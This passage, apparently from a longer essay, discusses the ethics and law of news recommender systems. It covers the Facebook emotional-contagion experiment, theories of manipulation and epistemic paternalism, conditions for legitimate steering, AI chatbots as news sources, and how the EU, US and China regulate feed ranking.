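*Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) is a useful test because the influence was real, deliberate and very small. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of more than 689,000 people without telling them. Software classed friends' posts as positive or negative by their words, then left some positive posts out of certain users' feeds and some negative posts out of others'. People could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages.

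The researchers counted emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand, and people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative ones. Both effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. Word counts are only a rough guide to mood, so the study can't show how anyone felt.

On the hidden-influence account, this was a manipulative practice. Users may have known that Facebook ranked posts, but they had no reason to suspect that it was withholding their friends' good news to see what would happen. The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy, but accepting a general policy doesn't make a particular influence visible. Susser and colleagues say that a person has been manipulated only if the influence worked, and we can't tell from an average difference of one word in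 a thousand which users it worked on.

It is less clear that the experiment bypassed reason. Moods can spread without any thought, but a person whose friends report bad news also has a reason to feel sad. On the trickery account, the verdict depends on which standard is used. Every post was genuine, but users in one group saw a gloomier sample of their friends' lives than the usual feed would have shown them, and any sadness this caused was to that extent unwarranted. That looks like trickery by an objective standard. By Noggle's 1996 standard, it was trickery only if the researchers were trying to produce feelings they considered inappropriate, and they seem to have just wanted to know whether feelings would spread.

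Klenk's account fits best because the software chose posts by emotional tone alone, regardless of whether they gave anyone a reason to feel better or worse. The researchers changed the feeds to see whether users' feelings would change, which is close enough to aiming to change those feelings, even if the researchers had no particular feeling in mind.

The table compares the experiment with three other cases. The last column describes a recommender that learns to provoke people although nobody meant it to.

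| Account | Mike's open guilt trip | The friends' secret articles | Facebook's experiment | Unintended provocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes, as a practice | No |
| Bypassing reason | Only if any non-rational influence counts | No | Possibly | Only if intention isn't required |
| Trickery | Depends on who judges the guilt | No | Depends on who judges the feelings | Not on the 1996 version |
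| Carelessness | Yes, according to Klenk | No | Yes | Yes, if the company or software counts as careless |

No column has a clear yes on all four accounts. The accounts come closest to agreeing about Facebook's experiment and disagree most about unintended provocation, which is probably the most common of the four in news feeds. Carroll and colleagues' four parts help explain the difference. The experiment involved human intent and covertness, but its filter had no incentive because nobody had trained it to maximise anything. An engagement ranking has an incentive and is hard for users to understand, but often nobody intends its effects on them.

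The SHAPE list helps identify three problems with the experiment: it was secret, the users' consent was doubtful, and it served the researchers rather than the users. The harm to a typical user was probably negligible, but Benn and Lazar's argument suggests that the experiment still matters because a single company could alter what 689,000 people heard from their friends without asking any of them. The company would have had that power even if the study had found no effect.

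## Whether a recommender may set out to change readers' views

Facebook's researchers apparently didn't mind which way people's feelings moved, but many proposals for better recommenders aim to move readers in a particular direction. Supporters of bridging want readers to think better of their opponents. Heitz and colleagues compare the effects of diverse recommendations to nudging, because such recommendations change people's attitudes in ways that are "normatively desirable". A common defence of these proposals is that a recommender will influence its readers whatever it does, so its designers should influence them for the better.

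### If every order influences readers

This defence comes from the debate over nudging. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could put the food that would do them most good first, arrange it at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or give them what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would defend the random or the harmful arrangement. Customers without firm preferences choose differently depending on the order, so she cannot rely on what they would choose on their own, though that option sounds the most respectful. The director should therefore arrange the food for their benefit and leave them free to take something else.

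A news site is in a similar position, because the column that undecided readers see first may affect the opinion they form. The site can't find out what they would have thought if the columns had come in no order.

The defence needs more than the fact that some influence is unavoidable. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, point out that the director can't avoid influencing customers but can avoid paternalism, for instance by maximising profit. Critics of nudging also see a moral difference between an arrangement that happens to affect people and one designed to affect them. Pedersen (2022) argues against this objection in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, describing it as one of substituted judgement, in which the designer imposes his will on others.

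Ivanković and Moles think the critics are right about some designers, but not about those who can predict the effects of all their options. Their cafeteria manager, Carolyn, can predict what customers as a group will choose under every arrangement, including the existing one. Bill knows the effect of only one arrangement and tries it out. A customer who dislikes being steered has a fair complaint against Bill, because he could have left his idea alone. Carolyn would have been choosing an effect even if she had kept the existing arrangement. If a successor with the same knowledge found her layout already in place by accident and kept it, he would be as responsible for its effects as she was.

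By this reasoning, a platform whose own tests show that its ranking makes people angrier can't excuse itself by saying it changed nothing. But this applies only to effects the platform can predict. Companies know a great deal about what raises clicks and much less about what changes opinions. Changes in opinion are hard to detect even in trials with thousands of participants. On political attitudes, most companies are therefore closer to Bill than to Carolyn.

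The larger gap is that Ivanković and Moles's argument is, as they say, neutral about where a designer should steer people. It establishes only that being undesigned doesn't count in an arrangement's favour. Suppose the city news site has to put one of its two columns on top, and it knows from tests that 52% of readers support the charge when the supporting column comes first and 48% when the opposing column does. It could toss a coin for each reader, which would leave overall support at about 50%. The order would still influence individual readers, but the site would not be pushing them all the same way.

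Ivanković and Moles doubt that randomising is practical in many settings, since it is hard to imagine a randomly designed park. Randomising is easy with two columns but doesn't help much with a whole feed, where a random selection would bury the council's announcement among jokes and reproduce any slant in the available material. Sunstein and Thaler could dismiss randomness in the cafeteria because hardly anyone disputes that fruit is healthier than cake. A city holds a vote on whether to charge drivers because there is no comparable standard for that decision.

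### Improving people's beliefs without asking them

A site might reply that it doesn't want to decide the vote, only to stop people from voting on the basis of false information. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with how people inquire, without consulting them, to improve what they believe. In 1991 Alvin Goldman gave the example of a judge who keeps a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors would probably give them too much weight. In *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson considers Goldman's definition quite narrow because it focuses on withholding evidence. Recommenders also add and reorder items.

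Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, explains why a paternalist might not ask for people's consent before intervening. People are prone to bias but overestimate their own reasoning, so they see why others need help but not why they need it themselves. If a site corrected false claims only for readers who requested it, it would miss many of the readers who believed them. The difficulty is that the site's designers are presumably just as overconfident.

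Joshi (2025) raises another problem in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*. People can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on what they already know. Suppose the city site hides a post that wrongly puts the charge at £20 a day. The post also names the firm that will run the cameras, and a few readers would have recognised it as belonging to a councillor's brother. Hiding the post protects most readers from an error but also keeps those few from discovering a scandal. To avoid such side effects, the site would need to know what each reader already knows, and it can learn little of that from clicks. This is a good reason to add a correction to a post rather than hide it. It is a weaker objection to ranking in general, because every ranking keeps some useful evidence from somebody.

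A real example is Click-Gap, a ranking change Facebook made in April 2019. Donohue (2023), in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants’ relationships with their users*, explains that it lowered the ranking of posts linking to sites that got many more clicks from Facebook than from the rest of the internet. People reach the *New York Times* in many ways, while a site built to spread false stories may depend almost entirely on Facebook. A small independent publication may also depend on Facebook this heavily, so the change could penalise it too. Facebook wanted users to be better informed and applied the change regardless of their wishes, and some philosophers have defended this as justified epistemic paternalism.

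Donohue objects that a technology company is not like a parent to its users, so nobody should encourage it to act like one. But Donohue also rejects the label "paternalistic". If acting for someone's good makes a policy paternalistic, a company could escape the charge by ceasing to care about its users, which would be terrible advice. For Donohue the important question is whose decision it is. A mother may insist that her son wear a coat in freezing weather, but he normally gets to choose the colour.

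On this view, control of Facebook's feed belongs partly to the company and partly to its users and society. Donohue tentatively offers three reasons: the platform has huge influence, users depend on it for things they can't get elsewhere, and they helped make it successful before the company changed it. The company may therefore owe users more control, perhaps including a way to refuse updates. These reasons apply less to a local news site that readers can easily replace.

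### Four things a site might want to change

The city site might want more readers to know that the charge is £8 a day, or to have seen the best arguments on each side. It might want drivers and cyclists to feel less contempt for one another, or more people to support the charge. These aims become harder to justify in roughly that order, because the site increasingly substitutes its own judgement for its readers'.

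Anyone can check the price, and people on both sides normally want to get it right, so a site that corrects readers' mistakes about it helps them do what they were already trying to do. Showing readers other views takes more judgement, because somebody has to decide which views are worth showing, but readers still draw their own conclusions.

A site that tries to reduce contempt is trying to change readers' feelings in a particular direction. No fact establishes how warmly a driver should feel towards cyclists, and some contempt may be deserved. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift such attitudes raises "serious ethical and political questions". But they don't aim to reduce disagreement, and people who despise each other less can still vote as they did before.

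A site that uses its ranking to change readers' positions on the charge interferes with a decision that the vote is supposed to leave to them. If the site is wrong about the charge, the vote is less likely to correct the mistake, because the site has influenced the voters. Journalists may still persuade readers. A columnist can argue openly for the charge, and readers can look for weak points in the argument. That is different from using the ranking to limit how many people see the reply.

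Not everyone would accept this order. Someone who distrusts fact-checkers may prefer a site that shows two views to one that rules on which is true. A peacebuilder may find it less intrusive to move insults down the page than to show people political arguments they didn't ask for, especially as these seem to have hardened some people's opinions on Twitter. Critics who think inequality matters more than polarization may think it worse to calm a mistreated group's anger than to persuade everyone else to support its rights. Some positions have wide support across party lines, such as the view that the loser of a fair election should accept the result. Promoting these may be easier to justify than trying to make people like each other.

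The aims are also hard to separate in practice, because learning the price may change someone's vote. Suppose the site tests two accurate explainers. Both raise the share of readers who know the price from 40% to 60%, but the first raises support for the charge by 3 points and the second lowers it by 3. These results give a site that cares only about knowledge no reason to prefer either. A site that picks the first because it raises support is trying to change readers' positions, even though every sentence in the explainer is true. To avoid this, the site could show each explainer to half its readers, or look for what each leaves out.

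### Conditions for legitimate steering

These objections suggest five conditions: openness, consent, easy exit, respect for readers' reasoning, and a goal that opponents could accept.

Openness means that readers can find out what the site is trying to change and how. A notice only partly achieves this. Ivanković and Moles describe a student, Jeff, who reads posters about how the cafeteria influences his choices and heeds them for a while, but stops noticing them when he gets busy with exams. Readers would probably stop noticing a label above a news feed in the same way. Openness also can't make a bad aim acceptable, just as a government can't justify propaganda by announcing it in advance.

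Consent can make an otherwise wrong act acceptable, but Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues note that it is hard to obtain for AI systems, because people may not understand them and may have no comparable alternative. Trials can make consent seem broader than it is. Stray and colleagues' participants agreed to take part in a study but did not know which ranking they had. That is reasonable in research with ethical approval, because knowing might have changed their answers. But they agreed only to a study of limited length, not to Facebook or X using the winning ranking on them indefinitely, and the platforms' other users agreed to neither. Blinding also limits the results, because a ranking that reduces hostility among people who don't know about it might have less effect once a platform announces it.

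Easy exit means users can turn off the steering without losing the service. Sunstein and Thaler rely on it as a safeguard against confused or ill-motivated planners. It gives more protection to people who object strongly than to everyone else, because most users never change a default.

Respecting readers' reasoning means giving them evidence and arguments, or making these easier to weigh, rather than relying on them not to think. Ranking by tone is a borderline case because people may reason better on a page with fewer insults, but a calmer page is not itself a reason to think well of anyone.

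The last condition draws on a suggestion by Ivanković and Moles that designers may need reasons that the people they influence could accept. The site's staff could apply it by asking whether they would accept the same rule if their opponents ran the site. Both sides can accept the aim of telling voters the price, but they cannot both accept the aim of raising support for the charge. Somebody who profits from the £20 rumour will reject even a rule about accuracy, so the condition has to be limited to opponents who are willing to follow the same rules themselves.

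How many of these a site needs depends on its aim. It can correct a price without asking permission. If it wants to use its ranking to raise support for the charge, even the consent of every reader might not be enough, because people who never visit the site will have to live with the result of the vote.

### Four cases from publishers to states

| Case | Open | Consent | Easy exit | Respects reasoning | Goal opponents could accept |
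|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher openly adds opposing columns | Yes | Partly, if readers stay after being told | Yes, with a setting | Yes | Mostly |
| Platform quietly demotes hostile posts | No | No | Rarely | Partly | Disputed |
| Owner secretly favours his own politics | No | No | Only by leaving | No | No |
| State requires approved values | Possibly | No | No | Rarely | No |

The publisher's case is the easiest to justify because the column is labelled and readers can skip it or reject its argument. Opponents may still complain that the editors chose a weak version of their view, so it would be wise to let those opponents suggest the writers.

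The platform's weakness is that it acts without telling its users. It already decides how prominent hostile posts are, and if it knows that rewarding replies raises their ranking, keeping the formula is also a choice. It could meet several of the conditions by publishing the rule, telling authors when it applies to them, and letting readers switch it off. People would still dispute the goal, because software that penalises hostility may also penalise justified anger.

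An owner who raises the scores of posts that favour his party fails nearly every test. This differs from newspaper owners' long practice of backing parties, because people who buy a partisan newspaper usually know what they are getting, whereas a platform's users may think they are seeing what interests them or what other people like. Announcing the policy would make the platform more like a partisan newspaper, though users who depend on it to reach their friends still couldn't easily leave. Ranking by engagement can produce a political lean by itself, so a lean in the results doesn't prove that an owner intended it.

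A state is different because it can punish people and because its leaders have a stake in what voters believe. In January 2018 Brazil's Federal Police announced a special group to "identify and punish" people who wrote fake news about election candidates. Coady (2019), in *The Trouble With 'Fake News'*, objects that the police were using the term to mean any false news, and so were claiming a right to censor whatever they judged untrue, with no law authorising it. The police said they were targeting falsehood, and accurate knowledge is normally the easiest of the four aims to defend. A state that required feeds to promote approved values would have an even weaker case, because there would be no fact to check. Requiring a range of views is easier to defend than requiring a conclusion, provided the government does not choose which views the range includes.

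### An AI assistant that selects and summarises the news

A reader can also ask a chatbot what has happened in the dispute over the road charge. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% call them their main source. The University of Oxford reports that the figures come from a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette notes that use is not rising in the UK or the US. More of the youngest adults (17%) than the oldest (5%) use chatbots for news, and use is higher among people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%) than in the population as a whole.

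An assistant has more control over what a reader learns than a ranked page does. If a page puts the supporting column fourth, the reader can still scroll down to it. A four-sentence summary may leave out the column's argument, and the reader has no list that would reveal the omission. Many people don't check the original articles either. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about this, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of everyone surveyed said they always or often clicked through to the source. On those rounded figures, more than half of chatbot news users do not regularly look at the original reporting. A third of users also ask chatbots whether a news source is reliable, so the same software may choose the story, summarise it and assess the outlet's reliability.

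In other respects an assistant can meet the conditions better than a feed. The reader has asked for something, can ask for the other side's best argument, and can question any claim in the answer. Asking follow-up questions is the most common use, reported by 42% of chatbot news users. But a person who asks for the latest on the charge has agreed to a summary, not to any particular slant in it. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* mentions that chatbots could reinforce what their users already believe or introduce them to a wider range of perspectives.

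A developer might respond by requiring its assistant to be politically balanced. The developer would then have to decide whether balance means proportional or equal space, on which participatory and deliberative theorists disagree, and which questions are open or settled. The assistant should give the true price of £8 rather than balance it against the rumoured £20, but it should not treat the merits of the charge as settled. Many real disputes fall between these, such as how much the charge would reduce traffic. If one developer's assistant answers such questions for millions of people, a small error in how it separates open questions from settled ones will tilt all their summaries in the same direction. Choosing between two columns by coin toss would not have this effect, and neither would a city having many newspapers with different editors.

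## Who may choose the objective

On the city news site, a small change in the weight given to the editors' rating put a different article at the top. Whoever sets that weight decides what thousands of people see first. Editors, the owners of the site or platform, readers, and public authorities all have a claim to set it.

### Four claims to decide

Editors' authority to choose the objective comes from knowing the news and having to answer for it. Readers can complain to them by name, and people they libel can sue. At a public broadcaster, they also work under a mandate from the state. But they are a small group and may mistake their own interests for the public's. Their claim to authority is weakest on a social platform, where they neither commissioned nor checked most of the posts.

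Owners pay for the service, and press freedom has long included an owner's right to decide what a newspaper stands for. Readers who dislike the result can leave, though leaving a large platform is harder. But owners may use the ranking for profit or for their own politics. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) objects that "a handful of American tech billionaires" determine how people see the world. It adds that Meta has a financial reason to steer people towards feeds where it can show more advertising based on their behaviour.

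Readers have the best claim over their own attention and beliefs. But few use the controls they have, and a badly informed vote affects everyone in the city. One reader's settings also can't change what politicians write to do well in everyone else's feeds.

Public authorities act for the whole population, including people who never open the app but are affected by it. They are also the only group that can force a large company to act against its wishes. The risk is that their leaders have a stake in what voters believe.

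These claims conflict less if each group decides a different question. Parliament could require platforms to disclose their criteria, an owner could decide that the site exists to inform local voters, editors could work out what that involves, and readers could adjust the result for themselves. In practice, engineers make much of the decision.

### How newsrooms make the choice

The BBC's Royal Charter requires it to inform, educate and entertain, and to serve all audiences. Software can't maximise these goals directly, so data scientists, product managers and editors build the BBC's recommenders together. The data scientists explain the trade-offs of each possible algorithm, such as whether a more accurate one would draw on a smaller part of the catalogue. Editors list difficult items, such as stories about politics, court cases or distressing events, and rate how a prototype handles them.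 The data scientists then adjust the algorithm or add rules that block certain items, and the editors rate it again. Once the ratings pass a threshold, they must stay above it for several weeks in a row before the public sees the recommender.

In 2023 the BBC still judged its live recommenders by click-through rate, and it had no measure of public value that it could optimise. The editors' role was therefore closer to vetoing recommendations than to choosing the objective. They could stop the software from recommending something harmful or unbalanced, but the BBC used clicks to judge which of the acceptable systems were successful.

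Van Es and Nguyen (2026), in *Balancing Needs and Values*, held workshops and interviews with journalists, editors, chief editors and the technical team at a leading Dutch online news platform that was trying to build recommendations around journalistic values. They found that this platform, too, tended to prioritise technical features that served immediate business goals, which they attribute to practical constraints rather than bad intentions. Some staff also had misconceptions about recommenders, which presumably made it harder for them to argue for other goals.

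Stray thinks part of the trouble is that newsrooms state their values as written principles, which engineers then have to translate. If the city site's editors ask for "a fair picture of the road charge", an engineer has to make editorial decisions about whether fair means equal numbers of columns for each side, whether the order matters, and whether to judge a single page or a whole week. Stray proposes that journalists and engineers write the specification together in forms engineers already use: metrics, datasets, methods for collecting feedback, and tests.

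For example, the city site's editors could label 500 old front pages as fair or unfair. Engineers could check any new ranking against the labels, and editors would discover any disagreements about a page before the software went live. The editors wouldn't need to know how to design an algorithm. This method gives editors more control over engineers, but it isn't a reason to give editors more say than readers.

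The Dutch public broadcaster NPO polls thousands of people a day about the public value of programmes they have watched, and uses the answers as a weight in its recommender. Swedish Radio relies on its journalists' judgement instead. NPO's method leaves out everyone who chose not to watch, so *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) proposes surveying a representative sample of Australians.

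Researchers would collect every article published on the commercial site News.com.au in a month. Software would describe each article, mainly from its headline, using features such as how well known the people in it are (judged by views of their Wikipedia pages), how emotional the wording is, how surprising the word combinations are, and how much it resembles clickbait. The software would group similar articles, and survey participants would rate a selection from every group for personal interest and public interest. A model would then predict ratings for the other articles.

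Meese and Herbertson had not yet run the survey when they published the proposal. The predictions may be the proposal's weakest part. A headline such as "Council publishes road charge estimates" contains no famous names or surprises, so the model would have to predict its importance from features that mostly describe what catches people's attention.

Averaging the ratings would also let the majority override everyone else. If nine people in ten give the interview with the night cleaners 2 out of 5, and the remaining tenth, who work nights, give it 5, the average is only 2.3. To prevent this, Meese and Herbertson want different weights for people with different civic outlooks. Night workers might then see the interview, but the people who know least about night work probably wouldn't.

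Lawmakers and researchers would also help set the standard that the public uses in its ratings. The survey would tell people what "public interest" means, using a scale that draws partly on Australian legislation.

### What the law allows in three places

| | Reader | Firm | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Can switch to a feed without profiling on the largest platforms, and can complain or go to court if the switch doesn't work | Chooses its objective, but must disclose its main criteria and, if very large, assess and reduce risks to public debate | Can fine platforms that break these rules |
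| United States | Can leave, or use whatever settings the firm offers | Can favour the views it prefers | Can't impose its own idea of political balance on a firm's editorial choices |
| China | Can switch off personalised recommendations | Must promote approved values | Can inspect algorithms and penalise firms |

None of these systems gives readers a general right to compensation because a feed changed their political beliefs.

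### Disclosure, risk and manipulation in EU law

The Digital Services Act regulates platforms that carry other people's content, so a newspaper's selection of its own articles mostly falls outside it. In the text that the Council of the European Union adopted in 2022, Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria that determine what people see and the reasons for those criteria's relative importance. The law firm Freshfields gives watch history, time spent and location as examples of such criteria. A platform can comply without publishing its weights, so X disclosed more than the article requires when it released its weights. A platform that offers several ways of ranking must let users switch between them directly from the feed.

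Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. That version might be chronological or show everyone the most popular posts. Meese and Herbertson point out that people can then only accept the personalised system or opt out of it. A reader can't demand a feed that ranks for public value.

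The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, in Articles 34 and 35, comes closest to regulating the objective. At least once a year, the largest platforms must look for any "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Their response must be reasonable and proportionate, and may include changing the ranking. The Act doesn't define good civic discourse, so each company makes the first judgement about what would harm it. Companies must also measure the harm, which a short internal test would probably miss.

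The European Commission can challenge a company's assessment. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the EU's first annual report on these risks, in November 2025, named algorithmic amplification as a danger to public debate. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* reports that in January 2026 the Commission extended an investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender, including the switch to a Grok-based system. The Commission had fined X €120 million the month before, but for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and withholding data from researchers.

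In July 2026 the Commission told Meta that, in its preliminary view, Facebook and Instagram had addictive designs that broke the Act. Meta could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* notes that a separate investigation of "rabbit hole" effects was still open. These cases mainly concern compulsive use and reduced well-being, which are easier to define as harms than a change in someone's politics.

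Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms to design their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. The Act's examples concern buttons and prompts, such as repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice, so it is doubtful whether the article covers a ranking that makes people angry. The article also excludes practices that consumer and data protection law already cover.

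The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI outright, and that ban has applied since February 2025. It covers a system only if all of the following are true:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- it thereby causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken
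- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act requires a decision and significant harm, so a change of belief is not enough. If the city site's late-night headlines led a reader to vote against the road charge, a lawyer would have to show that the technique was purposefully manipulative, although nobody had planned it, and that one vote in a local ballot did significant harm. The word "effect" helps the lawyer argue that unintended distortion counts, but the lawyer must still meet the requirement about the technique. The Act separately bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, and that ban also requires significant harm.

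Deliberate steering is easier to bring under the Act, which classes as "high-risk" any system intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. That classification brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. A recommender that a site built to raise support for the charge before a referendum would seem to fit this description, in which case the Act would regulate it but not forbid it.

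### Bits of Freedom against Meta

A Dutch case is the clearest test so far of what European readers can do about their feeds. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but switched people who chose it back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved between sections. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Bits of Freedom and other groups complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. Bits of Freedom then asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order before the Dutch parliamentary election on 29 October.

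The group won on 2 October. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that the court treated users' freedom to choose a recommender as fundamental to their freedom to gather information, which matters especially during an election. The court reasoned that someone who moves to another section of an app has not decided to undo an earlier choice, and that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue". It ordered Meta to remember the choice and make the option easy to find, but only for users in the Netherlands.

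Meta said it would need six to twelve months. The day before the election, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so the election took place without the change that the urgent case was meant to secure.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders on 10 March 2026 (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*). By then Meta had withdrawn its challenge to the finding that it had broken the law, but said it would contest that finding in full proceedings. The judgment is therefore mainly about urgency and penalties, and doesn't settle what the Digital Services Act requires. The court kept the penalty at €100,000 a day but raised the maximum from €5 million to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

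The group also argued that many users wouldn't realise that a small "v" beside Instagram's "For You" label opened a menu, but the court thought the symbol was familiar enough.

Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026 for all but about 4% of users, who had to wait until mid-March. In May it took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), published in August, concludes that Meta now seems to be obeying all the orders, though the two sides still disagree about whether it did so on time. Compliance was hard to check because Meta introduced the changes in stages and often shows different users different versions of the same screen.

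The case shows that a readers' group can get results without waiting for a regulator. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, has similarly complained that YouTube's option without profiling is confusing and hard to reach. Fabbri notes that the Commission has not officially explained how easy such options must be to find, so private cases may clarify this. But the right is narrow. A Dutch reader can now refuse Meta's profiled feed for good, but can't tell Meta what to optimise instead. Switching also doesn't remove accounts that the reader followed because the old feed recommended them, and this may be how a ranking has its most lasting effect on opinions.

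### Ranking as protected speech in the United States

American law starts from the rights of the company that does the ranking. In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws to stop large platforms from treating some political speech worse than other speech. Texas barred them from moderating posts based on viewpoint, and Florida limited how they could treat posts by or about candidates. The platforms' trade associations sued.

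In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might apply to. The majority also said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts by its own standards in feeds such as Facebook's and YouTube's main pages, much as a newspaper does when it chooses its articles. Under the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government, a state may not change that selection just because it would prefer a different political balance.

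The majority left open the case of a feed that responds only to what users do and applies no standards of its own. Oddly, the First Amendment might protect a platform that promotes its owner's politics more strongly than one that maximises clicks, because promoting politics is clearly expressive and maximising clicks may not be. Most real feeds would fall between the two. X's formula, for example, predicts users' behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights.

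If ranking is a platform's own speech, the platform might also have to answer for it in court. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in August 2024, in a lawsuit against TikTok over a child's death, and held that Section 230 didn't protect the platform's recommendations. Another appeals court took the opposite view in 2025, in a case against Meta. Neither decision helps someone whose only complaint is that a feed changed their mind about a road charge.

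### Approved values in China

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since 1 March 2022, require providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy". Providers must show content that fits those values in prominent places such as the home page, trending-search lists and pop-up windows. News services need a licence and may not distribute news from outlets that the state has not approved. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the authorities.

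The same rules give users some of the rights Europeans have. Companies must tell people that they use recommendations, publish the basic principles behind them, and offer a way to turn off personalisation. Users can also delete the labels a company uses to target them. The rules encourage companies to break up runs of similar content and forbid recommendations that lead users into addiction.

A right to opt out of profiling is compatible with state control of what everybody sees. A reader in China who turns off personalisation gets a selection that depends less on their history but still has to promote state-approved values. China's rules also forbid companies to manipulate rankings and trending lists to influence public opinion. This ban would be a reasonable protection against owners who push their own politics if the state did not require companies to promote its values in the same places.

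### The free-speech objection to required diversity

A law requiring feeds to carry a range of views would be much milder than China's rules, but opponents still see it as forced speech. A publisher that has to promote a column it thinks is wrong no longer controls its own message. Officials would also have to decide which views count. If they recognised only two sides of the road charge dispute, a proposal to make buses free might not qualify as either.

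Such a rule could even reduce debate. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave election candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had criticised them, partly because editors might publish less about politics to avoid the cost of printing replies. If the city site had to find and promote an opposing column every time it recommended one about the charge, it might recommend fewer of them.

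European courts and lawmakers also treat free speech as protecting the audience. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal described users' freedom to gather information as part of freedom of expression, and the Digital Services Act lists media pluralism among the rights that platforms must consider. On this view, a company's control over a feed can restrict free expression as well as exercise it. This weakens the objection but leaves open who should define diversity.

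Naudts, Helberger and colleagues argue in *A Right to Constructive Optimization* (2025) that the largest platforms perform a public function, so people have a claim, as citizens as well as consumers, to have their interests respected in what those platforms optimise. Following the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, they want recommenders to promote self-development (being able to learn and use one's abilities) and self-determination (having a say in one's own actions and the conditions of one's life). They think platforms should do this in ways that include everyone and treat people as political equals.

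The argument from public function answers part of the objection, because it places duties on a few very large platforms and leaves newspapers free to be partisan. The right also doesn't require platforms to show any particular opinion. A platform might satisfy it by letting people set their own goals for the feed, or by making sure its ranking doesn't bury small groups.

But an American court would probably ask why a company loses control of its expression by becoming large. The values are also so broad that regulators and judges would have to decide what they mean for a ranking formula, and people who don't trust the government to define diversity have little reason to trust it to define self-development.

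*Toward Constructive Optimisation* (2024), an earlier study, argues that regulation should reach further into the company, covering the goals managers set, business departments' targets, performance reviews and hiring as well as the ranking software. This makes sense given the Dutch newsroom study, where business goals influenced the recommender before anyone could optimise it for journalistic values. It would also be more intrusive. A government that inspected how a newspaper assessed its journalists could put pressure on their reporting, which is less of a risk when it inspects Meta's growth targets.

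Another option is to separate ranking from the platform. ARTICLE 19's *EU regulation of recommender systems in the Digital Services Act*, written while the European Parliament was considering the law, asked for exposure diversity, more user choice and the "unbundling of hosting and content curation". The platform would store and deliver posts, while other organisations offered competing ways to rank them. A reader could choose a feed from a newspaper, a trade union or a university, and no government would have to decide which one was balanced. ARTICLE 19 campaigns for free expression, so support for more diverse feeds also comes from advocates of free speech. But most users keep the default, so if the platform could choose it, the platform's owner would still set the objective for most people.
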